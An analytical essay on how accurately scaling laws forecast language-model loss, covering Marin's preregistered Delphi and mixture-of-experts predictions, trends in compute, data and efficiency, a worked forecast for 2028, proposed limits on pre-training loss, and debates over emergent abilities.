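Delphi is a set of 88 models that Marin trained to test extrapolation. The team fitted a scaling law to 81 runs of roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and held back seven larger runs: three with 10²¹ FLOP, three with 10²² and one with 10²³. The largest run, a model with 25 billion parameters, used about 300 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the preregistered forecast for this run was within 0.2% of the measured loss.

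*Meta Models* (2026), a later outside study that used the same data to test machine-learning methods for predicting training results, gives the Delphi team's average miss over all seven runs as 0.018 nats. If the losses were between 2 and 3 nats, the 0.2% error on the longest extrapolation is only about 0.005 nats, so the six smaller runs must have missed by about 0.02 nats on average. The longest extrapolation was probably more accurate than the typical shorter one by luck, so "within about 1%" describes the method's accuracy better than "within 0.2%".

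A plain fit of Chinchilla's formula to the same 81 runs missed the seven larger runs by 0.149 nats on average, about eight times the error of the team's forecast. Smooth data from a single recipe weren't enough for an accurate prediction, and a forecaster who had used this standard formula might have reported a break in the scaling law. The best method in *Meta Models* had an average error of 0.009 nats, but it missed the largest run by 0.032, and its designers could already look up the actual losses.

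Marin then switched to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. In April 2026 it started a run with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives the predicted loss as 2.252. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that the result was within 1% of that. A second such model, Snowball, trained on ten times as many tokens with about the same compute. It also finished within 1% of its target, according to Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*.

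The model from Marin's largest run so far has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. It finished pre-training on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, counting active parameters, the run used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their scaling laws to break down. Marin based its public forecast on runs 300 times smaller. Early in the run, Hall wrote that the losses were lining up with the predictions.

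This forecast is a weaker test than the earlier ones. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced that the team would keep improving the model during training, so the forecast was only a lower bound on performance. The team did change the data mixture partway through. A final loss worse than predicted would count against the forecast, but a better one wouldn't show that the scaling law was accurate, because the improvements could have caused it.

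| Model and year | Predicted by | Extrapolation range | Fixed beforehand? | Error | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | OpenAI | About 100 | The trend was, but not a figure for GPT-3 | Small, no figure | No |
| GPT-4, 2023 | OpenAI | At least 10,000 | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Small, no figure | No |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B, 2024 | DeepSeek | 1,000 to 2,700 | Unclear | Small, no figure | Partly: the model is public |
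| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | Meta | 3,800 | Yes, by Meta's account | Test score slightly too low, no figure for loss | Partly: the model and the small runs' losses are public |
| Delphi 25B, 2026 | Marin | About 300 | Yes, in public | 0.2% | Yes |
| Marin 129B, 2026 | Marin | Final run of 10²³ FLOP | Yes, in public | Under 1% | Yes |
| Snowball 67B, 2026 | Marin | Final run of 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | Yes, as a target | Under 1% | Yes |
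| Marin 535B, 2026 | Marin | About 300 | Yes, in public | None entered, because the recipe changed during the run | Yes |

### How good an error of 1% is

Total loss changes so slowly with compute that even a poor forecast can have a small percentage error. A fairer measure compares the error with the improvement the forecaster was trying to predict.

When compute grows 300-fold, from about 3 × 10²⁰ to 10²³ FLOP, the original and refitted versions of Chinchilla's formula both predict that loss will fall by 16% to 18%. A forecast that misses the final loss by 1% is therefore off by about 6% of the predicted improvement. That is a good forecast, and far better than assuming no progress.

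The same error looks larger when converted into compute. At 10²³ FLOP, the two versions of the formula imply that lowering the loss by 1% takes between 1.5 and 1.75 times as much compute. So a forecast within 1% of the actual loss can still be off by a factor of 1.5 or more in effective compute. This is harmless when a developer wants to know whether a run is working, but it matters more to someone trying to detect a slight flattening, because an error of this size could mask a modest slowdown over one tenfold increase in compute.

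### Whether the record is selective

Only some entries are strictly prospective predictions. Marin published its forecasts before the results existed. OpenAI says it finalized the GPT-4 prediction early, but it disclosed the prediction only after the run had succeeded. If GPT-4 had missed its target, OpenAI could have left out the chart comparing the prediction with the result. It released no such chart with GPT-4.5 in 2025.

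The published errors look suspiciously small next to those from systematic refitting, which were about 4% at best for Choshen and colleagues and about 6% for Zhao and Ren. Selective publication would produce this gap, but so would better technique, since many of the older model families have few models and their developers did not tune them for extrapolation. Marin's errors were 1% or less on forecasts that it could not quietly withdraw, which suggests that better technique is at least part of the explanation.

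Failed runs are harder to count because companies seldom document them. Marin, by contrast, has a policy of sharing its mistakes as well as its code and data, and it published a retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model whose loss kept jumping during training. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, a blog post based on a conversation with an unnamed person, describes failures as common and predicts that new kinds will appear at each scale. It repeats an unconfirmed rumour that GPT-4's training went wrong at first because a low-precision number format rounded away small values when adding them to a large total.

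A failed run of this kind doesn't refute a scaling law. OpenAI's claim about GPT-4 covered only "properly-trained" models, and a developer who finds a bug will usually fix it and start again. That restriction makes the claim easier to defend, because a bad result can always be blamed on the training. A forecaster who wants to know what loss a company will achieve should also allow for the chance that the run goes wrong, which the curve leaves out.

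Changing the recipe after seeing the large run would make the prediction worthless, and there is no sign that Marin did this with its finished forecasts. But developers tune heavily beforehand, and some of that tuning selects for recipes that scale predictably. Dial writes that a forecast is meaningful only if the team puts effort into tuning it and launches an architecture that it trusts to scale. A design that departed from the earlier models needed larger advantages to justify the risk.

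Before launching the 535-billion-parameter run, the team fixed two problems. In about one small run in ten, a numerical error occasionally made part of the network's output layer collapse. Another design looked fine at the planned learning rate, but when the team raised the rate by 20%, the largest spikes in one training signal grew from about 6 times the median to about 60 times. A forecast made after this much work is evidence about a recipe that its developers have debugged and chosen partly because it behaved well, and the next promising idea from a research paper may not scale as predictably.

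Delphi's "recipe" is a rule that turns each compute budget into a model size, a number of tokens and a set of training settings. The team kept the rule constant, but the settings themselves can vary. The learning rate, for example, changes with the length of training according to a formula. If the rule gives poor settings at a size nobody has tried, the loss will miss the curve, even though a better-tuned model might have matched it.

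The choice of test text affects the accuracy of forecasts less than one might expect. DeepSeek measured loss on text distributed like its training data, which is the easiest case. OpenAI used an internal codebase that it had kept out of GPT-4's training, and Marin used Paloma, a benchmark that covers hundreds of kinds of English text and code. Kaplan and colleagues had already found in 2020 that losses on other kinds of text fell along with the loss on the training distribution, with a roughly constant gap between them. Forecasts may still be less accurate for text that is rare in the training data, such as text in a small language or a specialised field.

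### How many independent trials there have been

The table's eight rows amount to fewer than eight independent tests. Delphi's three runs at 10²¹ FLOP differ only in their random starting points, as do its three at 10²², so they show how much chance affects a result but do little to test the formula further. Marin's four entries come from one team and share many methods. OpenAI trained both GPT-3 and GPT-4, and Hoffmann and colleagues strongly influenced how later developers fitted their curves.

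The forecasts on this list also share a broader dependence, because every model is a Transformer, the standard neural network design for language models, trained largely on text from the web. If the web ran short of useful new text, or if this design had a weakness that appeared only above some scale, the forecasts would all start to fail together, and their earlier agreement would have given no warning.

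A count of about five seems reasonable: one for each of the four developers and one for Marin's change to mixture-of-experts models. Five successes provide limited reassurance, because even if 45% of such forecasts failed, a streak of five would still happen about one time in twenty. That calculation alone is too pessimistic, since the hundreds of small runs behind the fits also show that loss changes smoothly over the range they cover. But it shows why another success from the same team with nearly the same recipe should raise a forecaster's confidence only a little.

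Outsiders can now refit the losses from the 133 small runs behind Llama 3's scaling law, and those from Delphi's small runs. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) uses both sets to study how far apart two predictions can be when their curves fit the small runs almost equally well. Its method searches all the sets of constants that fit nearly as well as the best one, looking for the set that predicts the highest loss at the target size. If developers published that upper limit with their central forecast, a miss would be much easier to interpret.

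### A comparison from particle physics

A test from outside language modelling is useful because it shares fewer of these dependencies. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) trained Transformers on about a billion jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. The models learned to identify the kind of process that produced each jet, so the loss measures errors in classifying jets rather than in predicting text.

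The researchers fitted Chinchilla's formula to 136 combinations of compute budget and model size, none above 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They then trained five larger models:

| Parameters | Compute relative to the largest fitted run | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5 | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10 | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19 | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
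| 126 million | 37 | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113 | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

All five predictions were within 1%. But the loss fell by only 3.5% between the smallest and largest of these models. A guess that the 397-million-parameter model would do no better than the 126-million-parameter one would have been off by 0.7%. The same percentage error is therefore much less impressive here than in Delphi, where the loss fell further.

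From the second model to the fifth, the predictions also shift steadily from slightly too high to slightly too low, with the measured loss falling by 1.6% where the formula predicted 2.1%. A missing floor on the loss would have this effect. The best fit put the floor at practically zero, but the researchers found that values up to about 0.2 fitted nearly as well. Repeated data could also be the cause, because the five large models went through the jets about 2.8 times, while the runs in the fit used each jet at most once. Four points can't distinguish these explanations from noise, but the pattern shows how a forecast can be within 1% of the measured loss while its slope is already too steep.

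The result still gives some support to scaling laws in general. The data and task are very different from text, and the fitted exponents differ too, with loss falling much more slowly as the number of training examples grows than it does in language. The same formula still extrapolated well. The right constants came from the recipe's own small runs, and constants borrowed from language models would have given a poor forecast.

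### What the record licenses

On this record, a developer who fixes a recipe, tunes it carefully at several small sizes and checks the fit on held-out runs can probably forecast the loss of a model with up to about 300 times the compute to within 1%. OpenAI's and Meta's results suggest that extrapolations of up to several thousand or ten thousand times can also work, but neither company has published error figures for them. The largest runs in the evidence used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

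The condition about the recipe matters in practice. Hall estimates that Marin's 129-billion-parameter model was in theory 6.7 times as efficient to train as a model using the Delphi recipe. By either version of Chinchilla's formula, 6.7 times the compute would lower the loss by 3% to 4% at that scale. Applying the Delphi curve to the new model would therefore have produced an error several times larger than any in Marin's own forecasts, even though the curve was still accurate for the Delphi recipe.

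Outside forecasters usually don't know the recipe for a company's next flagship model or the results of the company's small runs. For them, the 4% to 6% errors from refitting published families are a more realistic guide than Marin's 1%. The record gives them good reason to expect that more compute will lower the loss under a sound recipe, but they can't use it to predict how much compute the company will use, or when.

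## Putting a date on the forecast: compute, data and efficiency

A scaling law relates compute to loss but doesn't include dates. To forecast the loss a developer will reach by the end of 2028, a forecaster also has to estimate how much compute the developer will use by then, whether it will have enough text, and how much its training recipe will have improved.

These estimates come together in effective compute, which is the compute of a run multiplied by the efficiency of its recipe. Efficiency is relative: if a new recipe needs a third of the compute to reach the loss of an old one, its efficiency is 3. Suppose that compute grows by a factor c each year and efficiency by a factor g. After t years, the loss is

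L(t) = E + R · (c · g)^(−αt)

R is the reducible loss today, E is the floor and α is the exponent of the compute law. Fourfold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency multiply to give twelvefold growth in effective compute. The formula has no separate growth factor for data, because better data counts as efficiency. But a shortage of data would make each FLOP less useful, so the loss would fall more slowly than the formula predicts.

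### Growth of training compute

The usual starting point is the growth rate of training compute, which Sevilla and Roldán (2024) estimated at four to five times a year for 2010 to 2024 in Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*. GPT-3 and GPT-4 fit this rate well. GPT-3 took 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. Less than three years later, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an increase of 4.4 times a year.

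That trend describes models that were near the top of the range for training compute when they came out, and it is a poor guide to what one company will do next. Epoch AI argued in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025) that, for a while, OpenAI had more to gain from extra post-training on a smaller model than from another large pre-training run. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again.

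Anthropic also departed from the trend. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and a lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. Most Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some with far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Some of the models below that threshold advanced the frontier.

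A forecaster who started from GPT-4 and applied Epoch AI's growth rate would have expected frontier models to use about 4 × 10²⁷ to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. Most Claude models used at most a fortieth of that, and less than five times as much as GPT-4. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since McCandlish spoke only about most of Anthropic's models, and another company may have trained something much larger. But a forecast about one developer over two years should allow for the possibility that its compute doesn't grow at all.

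### Forecasts that compute would become unaffordable

Some researchers had expected compute to stop growing because it would become too expensive. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues compared the accuracy of published models with the compute they used, and concluded that progress along the same lines was becoming economically and environmentally unsustainable. In a 2021 follow-up, *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, they estimated that halving the error rate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, took more than 500 times the compute, and that reaching an error rate of 5% would cost about $100 billion.

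Nobody spent $100 billion on ImageNet, so that number was never tested. Companies instead spent their money on language models, which they could sell. Thompson and colleagues had the relation between compute and accuracy about right, but they couldn't use it to predict how much a company would be willing to pay for the next improvement.

Lohn and Musser (2022) made a more direct forecast in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They started from OpenAI's 2018 estimate that the compute of the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or about an 11.5-fold increase each year. At that pace, the cost of a single run would exceed US GDP before the end of the decade. They therefore expected compute growth to slow and progress to depend more on better algorithms.

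This was a good forecast of that trend. Compute grew about 60-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, whereas the old rate would have meant a 900-fold increase. McCandlish's account of where Anthropic's recent gains came from also fits their expectation about algorithms. But growth of four to five times a year was affordable and brought a great deal of progress, so a reader who took the report to mean that large-scale training was nearly over would have been badly wrong.

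The supply of chips and money also grew quickly. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a review of the state of AI in the second quarter of 2026, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, or nearly five times a year. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue at the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in the first part of 2026. As long as revenue keeps pace with spending, money is not much of a limit. But neither computing capacity nor revenue can keep growing this fast for many more years, and Second Thoughts expects some of the forces behind the build-up to run out eventually.

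The final training run may also be a small part of the cost of a model. Second Thoughts says a cutting-edge model costs billions of dollars, which only five companies have been able to afford. An Nvidia H100 chip performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a run achieves 40% of that, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, which comes to $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Most of the billions must therefore go to other things, such as experiments, post-training, staff and data. Such a developer could probably afford a much larger final run, so flat training compute is weak evidence that it has reached the limit of its budget.

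### Whether the text will run out

In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues compared the growth of training sets with the stock of human-written text. They expected developers to run out of high-quality language data, such as books, news and scientific papers, before 2026, and to run out of lower-quality text sometime between 2030 and 2050.

Their 2024 revision estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and moved the date by which models would use all of it to between 2026 and 2032. Other researchers had found in the meantime that carefully filtered web pages could train models as well as curated sources, so the old category of high-quality text was too narrow. Developers could also train on the same text several times.

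Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured what repetition costs in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained about 400 models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, and varied how often each one went through its data. In their fit, U unique tokens that a model sees once and then repeats r more times are worth

D′ = U · (1 + 15.4 · (1 − e^(−r/15.4)))

fresh tokens. Four passes over a corpus are worth about 3.7 corpora of new text, so the first few repetitions cost almost nothing. After that the value of each pass declines, and no amount of repetition is worth more than about 16 times the original text.

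When text runs out also depends on how small developers want their models to be. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens. But many developers overtrain, meaning they train a smaller model on more text than would give the lowest loss for the compute, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained. At 100 times, or 2,000 tokens per parameter, a run with the same compute needs about 180 trillion tokens.

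A developer that trains at 20 tokens per parameter would use up 300 trillion tokens in one pass at 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 270 times the 2026 ceiling for most Claude models. One that overtrains by a factor of 100 would use them up at 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 2.7 times the ceiling. Overtraining also raises the loss. By the refit of Chinchilla's formula, the smaller model's loss would be 0.024 nats higher than if the same compute had been split well between parameters and data, and about the same as that of a well-split run with a sixth of the compute. A forecaster who knows only the compute budget could therefore mistake the effect of overtraining, which the developer chose to reduce serving costs, for an error in the scaling law.

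Synthetic data, meaning text written by models, could extend the supply further. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite noisy web pages in cleaner styles, such as encyclopedia entries or questions and answers. Training on the rewritten pages together with the originals reached the same performance about three times as fast as training on the originals alone. Rewriting makes better use of the facts in a page but doesn't add new ones, so it is closer to efficient repetition than to new text. Synthetic data can add more in code and mathematics, because a program can check a model's answers and discard the wrong ones.

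The date in the first forecast had passed by the end of 2026. Large developers may well have used nearly all the text that Villalobos and colleagues counted as high-quality in 2022, but they don't publish their token counts, so it is hard to tell. Many readers inferred a slowdown from the forecast, but it has not happened. The research organisation METR, which studied Anthropic from the inside in the autumn of 2026, saw no evidence that data would be a significant bottleneck there in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Patel and Han consider the limits of synthetic data a crucial open question, but stress that they have no particular reason to expect a stall. The window in the 2024 revision has only just opened, so it is too early to score that forecast.

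### Gains from better recipes and better data

Efficiency is the hardest input to measure because it can't be worked out from records such as chip orders. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a scaling law with a term for publication year to models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every 8 months means that efficiency grows 2.8 times a year.

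Patel and Han tried to separate the gains from better data from the gains from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public text corpus, starting with GPT-2's recipe and a corpus of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. They trained models on combinations of recipe and corpus from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that maximum budget, six years of improvement in data was worth 12.0 times the compute, and the improvement in models was worth 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, since a simple additive model explained 88% of the variation in scores.

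Multiplying them gives a gain of about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year. This is slower than Ho and colleagues estimated, but the two studies measured different things. Patel and Han couldn't compare losses because their models were trained on different kinds of text, so they used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Data that is better by that standard may not lower the loss on a fixed set of documents by an equal amount. Filtering a corpus for educational pages, for example, could improve a model's answers to science questions but make it slightly worse at predicting forum posts.

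The scale of the experiment is a more serious limit. Its budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP is ten million times smaller than 10²⁶. Small models have little capacity and benefit from carefully selected data, while a large model can probably absorb a lot of mediocre text. Filtering a frontier model's data as strictly would leave so little text that the model would have to repeat it dozens of times. The 3.7 for model improvements is probably also too low for large runs. Patel and Han point out that much of that work went into making large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it into memory, and an experiment with small models doesn't measure that benefit. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is therefore reasonable evidence that data matters a great deal, but weak evidence about how gains divide between data and model improvements in a frontier model.

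More recent evidence suggests that progress other than compute growth has sped up. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

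This finding concerns only the change in the rate of progress. If compute grew at the same rate before and after October 2025, it could still account for a good part of the progress in both periods. The index also reflects post-training, so a doubling in its growth need not mean that pre-training efficiency grew twice as fast. The size of the change also depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times with different treatments of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check part of the conclusion.

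METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below half. In his model, software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45, where R&D compute is what a company spends on experiments rather than on the final training run. With R&D compute fixed, doubling progress would take about 3.5 times the labour. If both inputs grow together, doubling each is enough. A company whose researchers have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more compute, and that compute then accounts for part of the acceleration.

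If he is right, efficiency partly depends on compute, and a forecaster shouldn't treat the two as independent. A chip shortage would slow both. OpenAI's account of its own recent progress also suggests this. It attributes the steep fall in its models' losses in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, and less to automation. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress to algorithmic progress, and the rest to larger training runs and spending on data.

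### From growth rates to a loss in 2028

The invented company from the first section trains with 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026 and reaches a loss of 1.82. Its loss floor is 1.70, and each tenfold increase in effective compute removes 30% of its reducible loss.

The central forecast assumes that compute triples each year, which is below Epoch AI's trend because of what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 and 2026. Over two years, compute grows 9-fold and efficiency, which doubles every 8 months, grows 8-fold. Effective compute therefore grows 72-fold, or by 1.86 factors of ten. This reduces the reducible loss from 0.118 to 0.118 × 0.7^1.86 = 0.061, giving a forecast loss of 1.76 at the end of 2028.

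The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values:

| Input, over two years | Low | Central | High | Loss at the low value | Loss at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute | 1 | 9 | 25 | 1.785 | 1.752 |
| Growth of efficiency | 3.5 | 8 | 64 | 1.769 | 1.744 |
| Share of effective compute that survives a data shortage | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.768 | 1.761 |

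The low value for compute assumes that a company doesn't scale up, and the high value assumes that compute grows fivefold each year. For efficiency, the low value is the rate that Patel and Han's results imply. The high value assumes that METR's doubling of pace applies in full to pre-training, which turns a factor of 8 into 8², or 64. The data row is a guess, since nobody has published a good estimate of how much a data shortage would matter at this scale.

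Compute growth is the largest source of uncertainty, with a spread of 0.033 nats against 0.025 for efficiency and 0.007 for data. Most of that spread comes from the chance that the company keeps its runs at the same size. Efficiency matters more for how fast loss could fall, and on these assumptions faster efficiency gains give the lowest loss in the table. The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. For a 72-fold increase from 10²⁶ FLOP, Chinchilla's original formula with unrounded parameters predicts a fall of 0.050 nats, and the refit predicts 0.033.

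These differences look small because the loss is close to its floor, but a small error in the predicted loss can mean an error of years in the predicted date. The company would reach a loss of 1.76 in early 2028 with the high growth rates for both compute and efficiency, but not until late 2033 with the low rates for both.

A dated forecast also needs to name the event that settles it. The Indian Express reports that METR identified three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased when METR's assessment appeared in November. A forecast about the best model in existence in October would have had a different answer from one about the best publicly available model, and developers might publish either model's loss much later or never.

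### When developers decide to wait

All of this assumes that developers train the best model they can as soon as they can. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of its next pre-training run from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was a precaution to give the company time to strengthen its security and safeguards, and that no particular breach had caused it. He said it could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress.

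A forecast with a deadline close to a planned training run needs an explicit probability of delay, because companies train large models one at a time. If the invented company in the example finishes one model each December and the 2028 model slips six weeks into January, its best loss at the end of 2028 is still the 2027 model's 1.78 nats instead of 1.76. Two years without any growth in compute would have as large an effect. If progress followed a smooth trend instead, losing six weeks of growth would raise the loss at the end of 2028 by only about 0.002 nats.

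Agreed limits could hold the loss flat for longer. In the post that gave OpenAI's loss figures, Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements. They would not go past a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone, such as developing a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on its own code, compared with 0.76 for a recent model. Pachocki doesn't say in the post where the first limit should be.

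Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss applies whether a company improves its model with more chips or with a better recipe. By McCandlish's figures, the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that Anthropic had supported as a starting point for regulation in California would miss most of the company's 2026 models. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a similar comment on OpenAI's proposal from Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity. Tenobrus thought a loss measure much better than compute alone because gains in compute efficiency seem to be a very large part of the acceleration.

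But developers would first have to agree on how to measure the loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a limit in nats per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than equally good OpenAI models. Measuring the loss in bits per byte on a shared set of documents would remove most of this problem.

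A company could also evade the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns that letter a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite and it complies with any limit. Auditors would catch something so crude, but subtler versions may be hard to tell from legitimate changes in the training objective or the tokenizer. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, but only as part of a wider set of restrictions, because post-training could continue under it and might be enough to produce very capable AI researchers.

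They also worry that, unless a limit also covers research, companies will go on finding better recipes that they aren't allowed to use at full scale. When the limit ends or a company breaks it, the first new run can use all of those improvements at once. Suppose the invented company agrees to stay at a loss of 1.78 throughout 2028 while its efficiency and its supply of chips keep growing as before. Its first run in 2029 could go straight to 1.76 or below. On a chart of loss by date, this would look just like the plateau and drop that a shortage of chips can produce.

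So a forecast of loss by date should either state an assumption, such as that no developer accepts a limit before 2029, or include a probability that one does. The growth rates of the past decade are little help in estimating that probability, because no group of leading developers has agreed to such a limit before.

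## From predicted loss to predicted capability

Nobody can tell from a forecast loss of 1.76 whether a model will repair a program or pass a chemistry exam. To predict that, a forecaster needs a second curve that maps loss to task scores, and these curves have a much poorer record than the scaling laws for loss.

### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score

When OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss, it also tried to predict how well the model would write code. It used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the tests. OpenAI measured pass rates for models that had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and found that they roughly followed

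−(average of log pass rate) = a · C^(−k)

Here C is training compute, a and k are positive constants, and the average runs over problems. The left-hand side is zero if the model always passes, and it grows as pass rates fall.

Because the formula uses logarithms, a rise in the pass rate from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. Small models that nearly always fail can therefore still show a trend, given enough attempts to catch their rare successes. Sampling that many attempts takes a lot of compute, since a model that passes once in 10,000 attempts needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance of at least one pass. OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model in the series had solved at least once.

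OpenAI left out the 15 hardest HumanEval coding problems, sorted the other 149 into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI writes that the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. This was a success over a long extrapolation, but it doesn't cover problems that small models can't solve at all, which matter most to someone forecasting new abilities.

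Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the approach in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* by sampling from small models until a correct answer appeared. They predicted the coding performance of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before training it, and reported a deviation of 0.05%.

OpenAI also found a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolation would have failed badly. It tests whether a model can judge if a bet was a good decision. For example, someone accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 in return for a 10% chance of winning $10, and wins. The bet was still a bad one, but the win can mislead a model. Among OpenAI's earlier models, the larger ones did worse on this task, yet GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

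Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) found similar reversals in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*. They took eleven tasks on which larger models had done worse and tested still larger models. Scores kept falling on only four, and on six they fell and then rose again. They suggest that such tasks contain an easier, distracting task, such as judging a bet by its outcome. Medium-sized models are good enough to do the distracting task, but only large ones learn to ignore it. A forecaster with only small and medium-sized models would see a clean downward trend, and checking it against held-out runs from that range would not reveal the later reversal.

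### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples. On simple arithmetic such as three-digit addition, the smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, and scores jumped at 13 billion parameters (about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute). On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

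Loss fell smoothly over the same range. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

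| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token | Probability of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

The middle column falls steadily, while the last one stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, were measured with one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only for ranking the right option first. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string, the curve became smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did slightly better than chance.

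Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual improvement. The two sides disagree less about the data than about which score matters. If a model gets one digit of a ten-digit account number wrong, the money goes to the wrong place, so the jump in usefulness is real even when the probability of getting each digit right rises smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument helps a forecaster who can measure the smooth quantity in small models and knows how many steps the task needs. This is easy for arithmetic, but nobody knows how many steps it takes to prove a new theorem or whether mistakes are independent.

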